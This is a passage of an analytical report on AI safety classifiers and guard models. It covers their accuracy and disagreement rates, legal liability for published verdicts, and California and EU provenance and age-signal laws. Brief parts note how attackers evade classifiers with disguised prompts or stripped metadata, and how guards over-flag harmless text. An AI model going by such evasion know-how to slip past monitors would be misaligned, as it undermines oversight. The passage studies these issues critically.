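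A guard model is a classifier that its developer releases for others to run on their own systems. OpenAI released two in October 2025 under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language and gives it to the model together with the text to check. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, regardless of OpenAI's own usage policy on games. The forum alone decides what to forbid, though OpenAI's training of the model affects how it interprets the forum's rules.

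Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, comes with a policy. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* says that Meta trained the latest version on hazard categories based on a list from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium. Operators can edit the categories in the instructions they give the model, but many will probably keep Meta's.

Guard models also come with rules about their own use. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* is under the Llama 4 licence, so even an operator who only wants to filter its forum has to accept Meta's usage policy. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, a combination that Chae and colleagues argue doesn't work.

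A developer can also run the classifier itself and return verdicts on request, as OpenAI does for free with its moderation endpoint. The endpoint has thirteen fixed categories (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*), so the gaming forum couldn't add one for cheating. The forum would also have to send its users' posts to OpenAI.

Google's SynthID Detector checks where a file came from, not whether it is harmful. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in content its AI models produce, and the detector looks for it in files people upload. Finding the watermark is good evidence that Google's AI made or edited the file. Finding none is only weak evidence that the file wasn't made by AI, because another company's model may have made it.

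A developer can publish a list of verdicts it has already reached. Google Safe Browsing lists websites that Google believes steal passwords or spread malware. Child-protection organisations share lists of hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images.

| What an operator can use | Who decides what to look for | Who decides how much evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The operator | The model gives a yes-or-no answer, which the operator can influence by rewriting the policy |
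| Llama Guard | Meta, unless the operator edits the categories | The model gives a yes-or-no answer |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the operator sets its own threshold using the scores |
| SynthID Detector | Google | Google |
| Safe Browsing | Google | Google |
| Hash lists of abuse images | The organisation that compiles the list | The organisation that compiles the list |

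### How a verdict takes effect on someone else's system

Suppose the gaming forum installs gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts that threaten other players.

1. The operator writes a policy that separates real threats from talk about the game, and decides which posts to check. Checking every post with a large model is slow and expensive. OpenAI has the same problem with Safety Reasoner, a similar model it uses internally, and runs smaller classifiers first to choose what the larger one reads.
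2. The forum's software gives the model the policy and one post.
3. The model reasons about the post in writing and returns its verdict. In the version that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the reply ends with the word VIOLATION or SAFE.
4. The forum's software deletes the post, hides it until a moderator has read it, warns the author, or does nothing.

OpenAI takes no part in these steps. If the operator runs the model on its own machine, OpenAI doesn't learn the verdict or whether the forum acted on it.

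A service that returns a score leaves the operator to decide how to act on it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered the free Perspective API since 2017. It scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1, meaning roughly how rude the comment is and how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion. If one newspaper hides comments that score above 0.6 and another hides only those above 0.9, they use the same verdicts to enforce different rules. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

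Safe Browsing has an even wider effect because a few browser makers adopted it for all their users. Google's Chrome, Mozilla's Firefox and Apple's Safari all check websites against its list. If a site is listed, the browser shows a warning that the visitor can usually ignore. Google has no contract with the site's owner and can't order Apple to show the warning, but a listed site can lose visitors in all three browsers.

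Hash lists spread in a similar way, as platforms chose to check uploads against them. This material is illegal almost everywhere, so platforms have little reason to disagree about it, and a match usually leaves little doubt about what the image is. Platforms have less reason to accept another's verdict that a post is harassment, because they define harassment differently and two careful moderators may disagree about the same post.

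### Why one verdict can justify different actions

The classifier in the earlier example caught 95% of forbidden requests and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. When 1 request in 100,000 was forbidden, just under 1% of its flags were correct. If 1 item in 100 is forbidden, about 91% of its flags are correct, because out of 10,000 items it flags 95 of the 100 forbidden ones and about 10 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

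The gaming forum might see a rate like 1 in 100 if it checked only posts that other players had reported. It could reasonably hide every flagged post immediately and let a moderator restore the few flagged by mistake. Blocking every flagged message in a chatbot's ordinary traffic would be much harder to justify.

Published guard models can be much less accurate than the classifier in this example. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 gives results from Meta's own tests of the model on other models' answers. In English, it caught 69% of the unsafe answers and flagged 11% of the safe ones. If 1 answer in 100 were unsafe, only about 6% of its flags would be right. In seven other languages, it caught 43% of the unsafe answers and flagged 3% of the safe ones, so about 13% of its flags would be right if the same share of answers were unsafe. The safe answers in Meta's tests may be harder to classify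 than ordinary conversation, so the model might do better in everyday use.

An operator also can't assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation. Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores using a set of comments that was half toxic and half not. Suppose that 90% of the comments scoring 0.9 in such a set really were toxic, which makes the odds 9 to 1. On a forum where 1 comment in 100 is toxic, the odds for the same score are much lower:

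odds that the comment is toxic = 9 × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.09

This corresponds to a probability of about 8%. So if a newspaper copied a threshold that worked well on another site, most of the comments it hid could be harmless.

### How often guard models disagree

Studies from 2026 found high agreement between different guard models on simple exchanges and much lower agreement on complicated ones, so an operator has reason to consider more than price when choosing a model.

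*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with WildGuard, another open guard model, by having both judge whether a language model had refused or complied with a harmful request in each of 200 exchanges. The two agreed on 186 (93%). The 14 disagreements were evenly split, so neither guard model was consistently stricter.

*MUSE* (2026) compared WildGuard with GPT-5.2 prompted to judge whether answers were harmful. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 single exchanges but only 62.1% of 290 turns from longer conversations, in which an attacker tried to draw out a harmful answer gradually.

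The 98.3% is less impressive than it looks because almost all of the single exchanges were harmless. Two classifiers that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time even if they flag different things. Researchers correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

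Kappa was 0.65 for the single exchanges and 0.28 for the longer conversations. The figure for single exchanges implies that chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement. When the researchers also counted partly harmful answers as unsafe, agreement in the longer conversations rose to 77.9% and kappa to 0.53, so some of the disagreement was about how harmful an answer had to be to count as unsafe. The researchers confirm only for the single exchanges that both classifiers received the same text, so differences in input may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

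*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives three reasons why labels differ, based on language models that labelled the same answers. Some labellers do the task wrong, for example marking a safe answer as unsafe because the question was alarming. Some policies don't make clear how to label an answer that refuses to give forbidden information but explains how to search for it. And people have different values, such as whether they find a factual answer about sex acceptable. Better classifiers and clearer policies can reduce the mistakes and the confusion, but when values differ, the operator has to decide whose to follow.

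Guard models also differ in when they are designed to intervene. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's guard model, describes two approaches in public tests. Some tests require a classifier to block risky prompts before the main model reads them, while others require it to let borderline prompts through because the main model may answer them safely. A guard model that follows one approach will appear to make mistakes in a test designed for the other.

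### What happens on unfamiliar data

A guard model's published score may be a poor predictor of how well it will work on a particular website. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but did 57.2 percentage points worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. IBM's Granite Guardian had lower overall accuracy but did only 6.5 points worse on the new prompts.

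The researchers suspect that some models had learned the public prompts too closely, perhaps because their training data contained them. But the researchers had also disguised the new prompts as professional requests, while many of the public ones were openly harmful. Some of the 57.2 points are therefore probably due to harder prompts rather than memorisation.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger difference for a detector called protectai-v2. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items that the classifier catches:

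F1 = 2 × (share right × share caught) / (share right + share caught)

The detector scored a perfect 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 examples it had not seen before, meaning it correctly flagged none of the harmful ones. The two tests may have contained different kinds of harmful prompts, which would make the comparison less fair. Still, an operator who had read only the first result would have had no warning that the detector could fail this way.

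Classifiers can also flag harmless text because it contains alarming words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard allowed only 77% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. This would be a serious problem for the gaming forum, where players often talk about killing one another.

An operator using gpt-oss-safeguard can explain this in its policy, but the model may not apply the policy correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to apply several policies to each text. The larger version got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

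The test is stricter than those percentages suggest, because a mistake on any one policy made the whole result wrong. For example, a model that applied each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right only about 46% of the time if its mistakes were independent. On two simpler public tests, the larger version had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

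Perspective has performed worse on unfamiliar data, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed. When researchers used it to find uncivil tweets by members of Congress, its F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. An abusive word scored 0.97 in English but 0.10 in Hindi, so a website with Hindi-speaking users would have missed the Hindi insult at any reasonable threshold.

An operator can best test a classifier by labeling some of its own posts and comparing the labels with the classifier's verdicts. Even this test has limits for a small forum. If 1 post in 100 is forbidden, a random sample of 500 contains only about five forbidden posts. The operator would get a fairly good estimate of how often the classifier flags harmless posts, but a very rough one of how many forbidden posts it misses.

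### Why operators adopt verdicts anyway

Perspective owed much of its success to being free and fast, usually responding within a tenth of a second, and to saving publishers from labeling thousands of comments to train their own classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. They argue that each new user gave others a reason to use it too, because they could then compare results.

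Guard models are free to download, but running them costs money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* notes that the larger version fits on a single H100, an expensive Nvidia data-centre processor. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to this kind of safety reasoning in some recent launches. A small forum may therefore prefer OpenAI's free endpoint, even if its fixed categories don't suit the forum well. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the guard model to operators who have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk and don't need instant answers.

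Operators also benefit from sharing information about threats they have in common. A criminal who sets up a fake bank website may reach victims through many browsers and email services. Once Google has listed the site as dangerous, other companies don't have to discover it themselves. This works best when the companies agree that something is harmful and can recognise it when they see it again. Sharing information about harassment is harder because the attacker can write a new message for every victim.

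Legal risk gives operators another reason to filter. In 2017, the year Perspective appeared, Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. An operator accused of ignoring abuse can also defend itself more easily if it uses a well-known classifier than if it checks nothing, although being well known doesn't make a classifier good at protecting users.

### Why operators refuse or regret it

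The developer's policy may be wrong for the operator. A sexual-health charity needs to discuss subjects that a children's game should block, and a human-rights group may need to keep violent videos as evidence. The charity and the human-rights group could write their own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, but they couldn't change the categories of OpenAI's endpoint.

Errors are also hard to correct from outside. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. If a newspaper hid a comment like this, the commenter could ask the newspaper to restore it, but neither of them could fix the classifier. The commenter would have the same problem on every other site that used Perspective. Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Hartmann and colleagues call this response rare among commercial providers.

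An operator that depends on a service also has to accept its changes. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored a large collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A website that had kept the same threshold would have started enforcing a different rule without anyone there deciding to. OpenAI's moderation endpoint creates a similar risk because its standard model name always refers to the latest version.

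Jigsaw is closing Perspective on December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another one. Publishers have to find a replacement, choose new thresholds and test them. If they choose OpenAI's endpoint, they will again depend on one company that can change or end a free service.

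Depending on the service is more uncomfortable when a competitor owns it. A company that sells its own chatbot would have to send its users' text to OpenAI to use the endpoint, and OpenAI could withdraw access, as it threatened to withdraw its models from Cursor. A guard model avoids both problems because the company can keep running its downloaded copy, and its users' text stays on its own machines. But OpenAI doesn't have to release an improved version when attackers find new methods, and an old copy may gradually become less useful.

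Shared ownership could make these tools more dependable. OpenAI worked on gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, a non-profit that it formed with Google, Discord and Roblox to build safety tools for smaller platforms. Maginative reports that ROOST has $27 million in funding. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to pay for such tools, so that if one left, maintenance would slow but the service would continue. ROOST is a step in that direction, but most of the founders Maginative names are large companies that could lose interest at the same time.

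### Can a developer be liable for its verdict?

A company that publishes verdicts can face a lawsuit from someone it labels. The best-known American example involves Malwarebytes and Enigma Software, which both sell programs that find and remove malicious software. In October 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging two of Enigma's products as threats and "potentially unwanted programs", which disabled them on customers' computers. Enigma sued two days after the change, accusing Malwarebytes of hurting a competitor.

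The trial court dismissed the case because Section 230, an American law, protects companies that provide tools for blocking objectionable material. In 2019, the federal appeals court for the western states reversed the dismissal, holding that the protection doesn't cover blocking driven by hostility towards a competitor. The trial court then dismissed the case again, this time because it considered the labels opinions.

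The Ninth Circuit appeals court disagreed in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023). It held that when a security company calls a program "malicious" or a "threat", customers can reasonably understand this as a factual claim that the program is malware. Because that claim can be false, it can support a false advertising lawsuit. The court thought "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be a factual claim. One of the three judges dissented, warning that security companies might now face liability whenever a court disagreed with how they classified a program.

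In June 2024, the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* allowed Enigma's lawsuit against Malwarebytes to continue. At that stage, the judge had to assume Enigma's factual claims were true, so the order doesn't establish that Malwarebytes' labels were false or that it acted out of hostility.

The distinction between "malicious" and "potentially unwanted" gives companies an incentive to use vague labels, but vague labels are less useful for deciding what a browser or website should block. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, expects most security companies to stop flagging one another's products, even when the flags would be correct and protect customers. His prediction is plausible because defending a case for eight years is expensive even if the company eventually wins. But a rule that protected every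 label would let a company disable a competitor's product and call it a safety measure.

An AI developer would take a similar risk if it published a list that called a competitor's chatbot malicious. Malwarebytes showed its labels next to an "Upgrade Now" button in a free trial, which helped Enigma argue that the labels were advertising. A free list with nothing for sale beside it would be harder to attack as advertising. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes the policy, runs the model and decides how to act on the result, so someone whose post is removed has more reason to blame the operator than OpenAI.

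The Enigma ruling may not help ordinary people much. Goldman notes that someone who isn't a competitor may be unable to sue under the same false-advertising law. So if a detector wrongly labels an illustrator's drawing as AI-generated, the illustrator might have to persuade each website to ignore the verdict.

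## Can the law make outsiders follow, and should it?

When a detector mislabels an illustrator's drawing, the illustrator has no contract with the detector's developer, and the websites that rely on the label may not have one either. The developer can't impose duties on any of them, but a legislature can, because a statute applies to people whether or not they agreed to it. California and the European Union have passed laws that come close to requiring one company to act on what another company's software reports.

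### California's rules on marking AI content

The California AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It addresses only whether an AI system made or altered an image, video or sound recording, and it doesn't require marks on text.

Developers must put a provenance signal, such as an invisible watermark or signed metadata, in the content their systems produce. Where technically feasible, the signal must include the company, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Each developer must also offer a free tool that reads these signals. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the tool only has to recognise the developer's own content, so someone checking a suspicious photograph may have to try several companies' tools.

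For its first eight weeks, the Act relied on licences to keep the signals in place. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* required developers to bind their licensees by contract to keep the marking function. If a developer learned that a licensee had removed the function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley, who doubt that courts would enforce such licences, called this "a best-effort approach with very little incentive to comply."

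California replaced that rule on September 30, when the governor signed an amendment called SB 1000. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new process.

1. When a developer licenses a system, it tells the licensee what the Act requires.
2. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or notify it of the problem.
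3. A licensee that receives this notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and offering it, including any copies. It must tell the developer which it did.
4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits that it has done neither, the developer reports it to the state's Attorney General.

The licensee can therefore have up to a week after the developer discovers the change. In return, the state gets a more dependable rule, because the licensee's duty now comes from the statute and applies whether or not copyright protects the weights or a court would enforce the licence. The developer also no longer has to punish anyone, since it can warn the licensee and leave an unresolved case to the Attorney General.

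Developers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. A duty to monitor would be impossible to meet for downloaded models, and for other models it could mean reading customers' private work. But a developer that doesn't monitor will rarely discover violations itself, so the process will mostly depend on other people's complaints.

In the earlier example, A retrained an image model and gave B a copy without the licence. Suppose A also removed the step that marks the images. If the developer finds out and can identify A, A has to restore the marks or stop using the model. But the law may not apply to B, who never received a licence and so may not count as a licensee.

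B might have duties as a developer if he puts the model on a public website. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold, as the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) also reports. The Act now covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system that the public can use in California. A court would have to decide whether passing on A's altered model counts as producing a system. If B only runs the model at home, the state is unlikely to discover that his pictures carry no marks.

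### What platforms will have to do

Starting January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will apply even to websites that have never dealt with an AI developer. It covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. They must check content for provenance signals that follow a widely adopted standard, tell users what the signals show, and let users inspect the details. They also can't knowingly remove the signals if keeping them is technically feasible.

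Under a separate ban, sites that host downloadable models can't knowingly offer a system that doesn't mark its output as the Act requires. If B uploads the altered model to such a site and someone reports it, the site has to take the model down.

These rules require outsiders to pass on a developer's statement about where a picture came from, but not to enforce the developer's usage policy. If a picture carries OpenAI's signal and breaks OpenAI's harassment rules, a social network has to show users that an OpenAI system made it, but the Act lets the network leave it up.

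The 2024 Act let developers mark content in formats that followed no common standard, but the 2025 bill required platforms to read only standard formats. A developer could therefore have marked every image without any platform having to read the marks. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both the original Act and SB 1000, gave this mismatch as one reason for the rewrite, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). Signals now have to follow a widely recognised standard or work with one.

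Standard signals can still fail. TechInformed explains that people can strip the metadata used by C2PA, the leading standard, although developers can add a watermark that lets software find a copy stored elsewhere. Someone could also attach a real photograph's metadata to a fake. The California Legislature's *AB 2713* (2026) proposed letting platforms offer the metadata as a separate download, in a format that is hard to attach to other content.

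The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation for developers and large platforms. One continuous violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, which the largest platforms could easily afford. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalty, but developers can't. If a platform stripped OpenAI's signals, OpenAI would have to persuade one of those officials to act.

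### What the EU's AI Act does with usage policies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies to companies that build on their models, but it doesn't make those policies law. A software company in Lyon that builds on Claude should therefore know what Anthropic forbids. If it ignores one of those rules, it may have broken its contract with Anthropic, but it has broken the AI Act only if the Act also forbids what it did.

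The Act can impose duties directly on companies that change a system. William Fry's *The Role of Acceptable Use Policies in AI* explains that a user who changes a general-purpose system's intended use in a way that makes the system high-risk or prohibited could count as its provider and take on a provider's obligations. A company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants might be in this position. The original developer's usage policy could help show that the developer never intended the chatbot for hiring, but the company's obligations would come from the Act, not from the policy.

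The EU also has rules for marking AI content. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (EIN Presswire, 2026), a press release about Becker's law, the chairs of the group that worked on the European rules say that California's Act helped them negotiate. They say that the two sets of rules are aligned and that the European rules start on August 2, 2026. If the rules stay aligned, a developer can use one marking system in both places and has little reason to switch it off for customers elsewhere.

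### When one company has to believe another

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, or AB 1043, goes further than the marking rules because it tells companies how much weight to give another company's signal. From January 1, 2027, makers of phone and computer operating systems must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account. An app's developer must request the resulting signal when the user downloads and opens the app. The signal gives one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. The IEEE Standards Association's *California’s Online Age Verification Bill* notes that the transition for existing users runs into mid-2027.

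The California Legislature's *AB 1043* requires the app's developer to treat the signal as the "primary indicator" of the user's age. The law treats a developer that has received the signal as actually knowing the user's age group, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) explains that this stops developers from turning "a blind eye" to children on apps meant for older people.

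If the developer's own records contain clear and convincing information that a user's age is different from what the signal indicates, the developer has to rely on that information instead. For example, if the signal identifies a user as an adult but she has given the app a school record showing that she is 12, the app's developer can't rely on the signal to treat her as an adult.

The signal can easily be wrong because the operating system's maker doesn't have to check it. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that the maker only passes on what the account holder enters. A child who sets up her own phone and claims to be 30 will appear as an adult to every app that relies on the signal.

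The penalties are high enough to make companies take the law seriously. *California AB 1043*, a page from the Free Speech Coalition, an advocacy group, lists them as up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and up to $7,500 for intentional ones. An app developer that negligently ignored the age signals of 10,000 children could owe $25 million.

A legislature could copy this structure for AI classifiers. It could require a platform to treat a developer's verdict that a post is harassment as the main evidence, and assume that the platform knew about every post the classifier flagged. The table compares that hypothetical law with the two that California has passed.

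| | AI Transparency Act | AB 1043 | A law on AI classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal reports | Whether a particular AI system made or altered the content | The user's age group | Whether the content breaks a rule |
| Where the answer comes from | The system that made the content | Whoever set up the account | A classifier's estimate |
| What the recipient must do | Show it to users | Treat it as the main evidence of age | Treat it as the main evidence of a violation |

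Neither of the California laws nor the EU's AI Act contains a general requirement that outsiders follow an AI developer's classifier, though laws elsewhere may differ. Both California laws deal with questions of fact, which have a right answer even when the signal is wrong, whereas whether a joke is harassment often depends on who is judging it.

The assumption of knowledge would also work badly when violations are rare. In the earlier example with 10 million items, a classifier flagged about 10,100, of which 95 were forbidden. The law would treat a platform as knowing about 10,100 violations, when about 10,000 of them hadn't happened. The platform would have to review or delete all the flagged items, and deleting them would be cheaper.

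### The case for binding verdicts

Developers can change a classifier much faster than a legislature can change a law. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier about two months after it released Fable 5. California passed its Transparency Act in 2024, delayed its start from January to August 2026, and rewrote it within two months of its taking effect. Becker explained that the technology had changed and the Act no longer accurately described the leading ways of marking content.

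This is a better argument for leaving technical details out of statutes than for letting developers decide what to forbid. Legislators don't need to update a ban on making sexual pictures of real people without their consent when someone invents a new way to disguise a prompt. Legislatures can also act quickly when few people object. The state Senate passed SB 1000 by 33 to 1, and the final version took effect the day the governor signed it.

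Developers also know things that most platforms, such as small forums, don't. Anthropic can compare attacks across many accounts, and its probe uses the model's internal computations, which no outsider can see. This knowledge helps a lot in deciding whether a strange prompt is an attempt to get instructions for a weapon, but much less in deciding what a sexual-health charity should be allowed to show.

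A common classifier would also stop people from looking for the weakest one. Suppose five websites use different classifiers, each of which catches 95% of forbidden posts, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who tries all five has this chance of getting a forbidden post past at least one:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

With one shared classifier, the chance would be 5%. The real difference is smaller because classifiers tend to make similar mistakes. But a victim of fake nude pictures now has to ask each website to remove them, and would benefit if one decision applied everywhere.

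Suppose each of the five sites' classifiers also blocks 1 harmless post in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, all five will almost never block the same harmless post, so its author can publish it somewhere. If the sites share a classifier, it will block 1 harmless post in 1,000 on all five. An attacker who finds a way past the shared classifier can also use that method on every site.

### Who should write the rules?

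Henderson and Lemley think that "statutory provisions, not private fiat" should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They accept that regulation can be unreasonable, and they oppose proposals to restrict or ban open-source models. But people can lobby against a bad bill or vote out the politicians who passed it. A developer can change its usage policy on its own, and it has no particular reason to put the public's interests first.

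Such a law would also remove one of the main protections people have against a private rule, the ability to go elsewhere. Someone who loses an Anthropic account can try another company. Anthropic overturned 42,000 account bans in the first half of 2026, so mistakes are common enough to matter. If other companies had been required to honour each ban until Anthropic reversed it, those users would have been shut out of the other companies' services too.

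Developers also barely enforce some of the rules in their own policies. Henderson and Lemley found that some policies banned using a model for professional advice, while the models readily answered medical, financial and legal questions. A law that made those policies binding would hold outsiders to a stricter standard than developers apply to their own products. It could also spread bad rules. Henderson and Lemley argue that a blanket ban on using AI for medical diagnosis could harm the public if many companies adopted it.

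Still, Henderson and Lemley see some value in enforceable private terms, which could cover harms that the government can't. The First Amendment prevents American lawmakers from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but private companies can refuse to help produce it. Henderson and Lemley would support enforcing a few narrow rules on responsible use.

A company can ban lawful hate speech because it is acting for itself, but that doesn't support a law requiring everyone to follow a developer's verdicts. If California ordered every forum to delete whatever Anthropic's classifier labeled hate speech, the state would be restricting the speech. The private rules would lose their main legal advantage by becoming compulsory, and the forums could challenge the order in court.

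Binding verdicts would also give developers power over their competitors. OpenAI could lawfully refuse to supply a rival, but it couldn't order the rival's other suppliers to stop. If a statute made OpenAI's verdicts binding, the company might be able to do nearly that, for example by classifying a rival's product as unsafe. Developers already have more reason to enforce their rules against competitors than to enforce the rules that protect the public.

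Private rules can influence officials even without such a statute. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Melissa Holyoak, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on AI outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. If the commission adopted that view, a ban that OpenAI wrote to protect its business would help define unfair competition even for companies that never agreed to it.

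Legal enforcement could also harm researchers. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers over unwelcome results, accusing them of copying the companies' models in violation of the terms. At present, a researcher with good lawyers might defy the threat. That would be much harder if the terms had the force of law.

Even a narrow statute can hinder research. A university might turn off a model's marking function to test whether detectors can recognise unmarked images. If the developer finds out, the university could have 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the model. Morrison Foerster mentions no research exception in its summary of the changes.

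### Public standards and approved licences

A legislature can impose a public duty without writing every technical rule itself or handing the job to OpenAI. In its marking rules, California's legislature decided that people should be able to learn whether an AI system made a picture, but left the file format to standards bodies, which can revise it without a new statute.

This works because choosing a format raises few moral questions. A standards body could also write a common definition of harassment, but it would then be deciding what people may say. Large companies can afford to send more staff to its meetings than a small forum can, so the definition might closely resemble those companies' existing policies.

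SB 1000 also shows how to limit small developers' dependence on large ones. It lets small developers direct users to another organisation's tool for reading signals instead of building their own. If Google's tool became the usual choice, small developers would still rely on Google, but they could switch to any other tool that meets the law's requirements.

The government could also approve a developer's rules before they bind anyone. Henderson and Lemley quote a 2024 report in which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested that officials could review model licences before developers release the weights. An agency could remove a ban on competing products or add an exception for research. But approving a licence wouldn't help anyone find the people who break it, and an official who demanded too many changes could delay useful models for months.

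### Accredited classifiers

Under an accreditation system, an independent organisation would test classifiers and publish their error rates. The law could then give some protection to a platform that used any accredited classifier properly, without requiring a particular developer's product. Developers would have to compete for these customers, and a platform could switch to another classifier if its current one kept flagging harmless posts.

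Testing for false flags would be fairly easy because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. If a classifier flagged none of 300,000 harmless items, the tester could be about 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 similar ones. Measuring missed violations would be harder because the tester needs realistic forbidden examples. If a classifier caught 95% of 400 examples, its true detection rate on similar material would probably lie between about 93% and 97%, but attackers would then start writing prompts unlike any of those examples.

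A certificate would also cover only one version of a classifier, so frequent updates would cause the tester the same problem they cause customers who have to approve a developer's monitoring software. Platforms might choose the most lenient classifier that passed, so the minimum standard would matter a great deal.

California has started to build some of the institutions that accreditation would need. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two recent laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". As CBS News describes them, the laws cover audits of AI systems but don't require anyone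 to accept an audited system's verdicts.

### Independent appeals

An appeals body could help people who have no contract with the developer. The mislabelled illustrator could send it her sketches and earlier drafts instead of having to persuade every website separately, and it could order the developer to correct the label. The developer's competitors couldn't decide the case.

The number of appeals would be large but manageable. Anthropic alone received 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, which is roughly 33 people working full time for six months. If a fair review took half an hour, the office would need about 200 people for Anthropic alone. It could charge developers for each appeal they lost, which would give them a reason to make fewer mistakes.

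The office would need access to the evidence, so zero data retention and client confidentiality would obstruct its reviews just as they obstruct a developer's.

The correction would then have to reach everyone who had received the original label. A website that checks each picture with the developer's service would get the new label the next time it checked. A website that had saved the old label would need a notice to correct its records, and so would any company it had passed the label to. The law would have to require developers to keep a list of those recipients, which is easy for a paid service with registered customers but impossible for a classifier that people download and run themselves.
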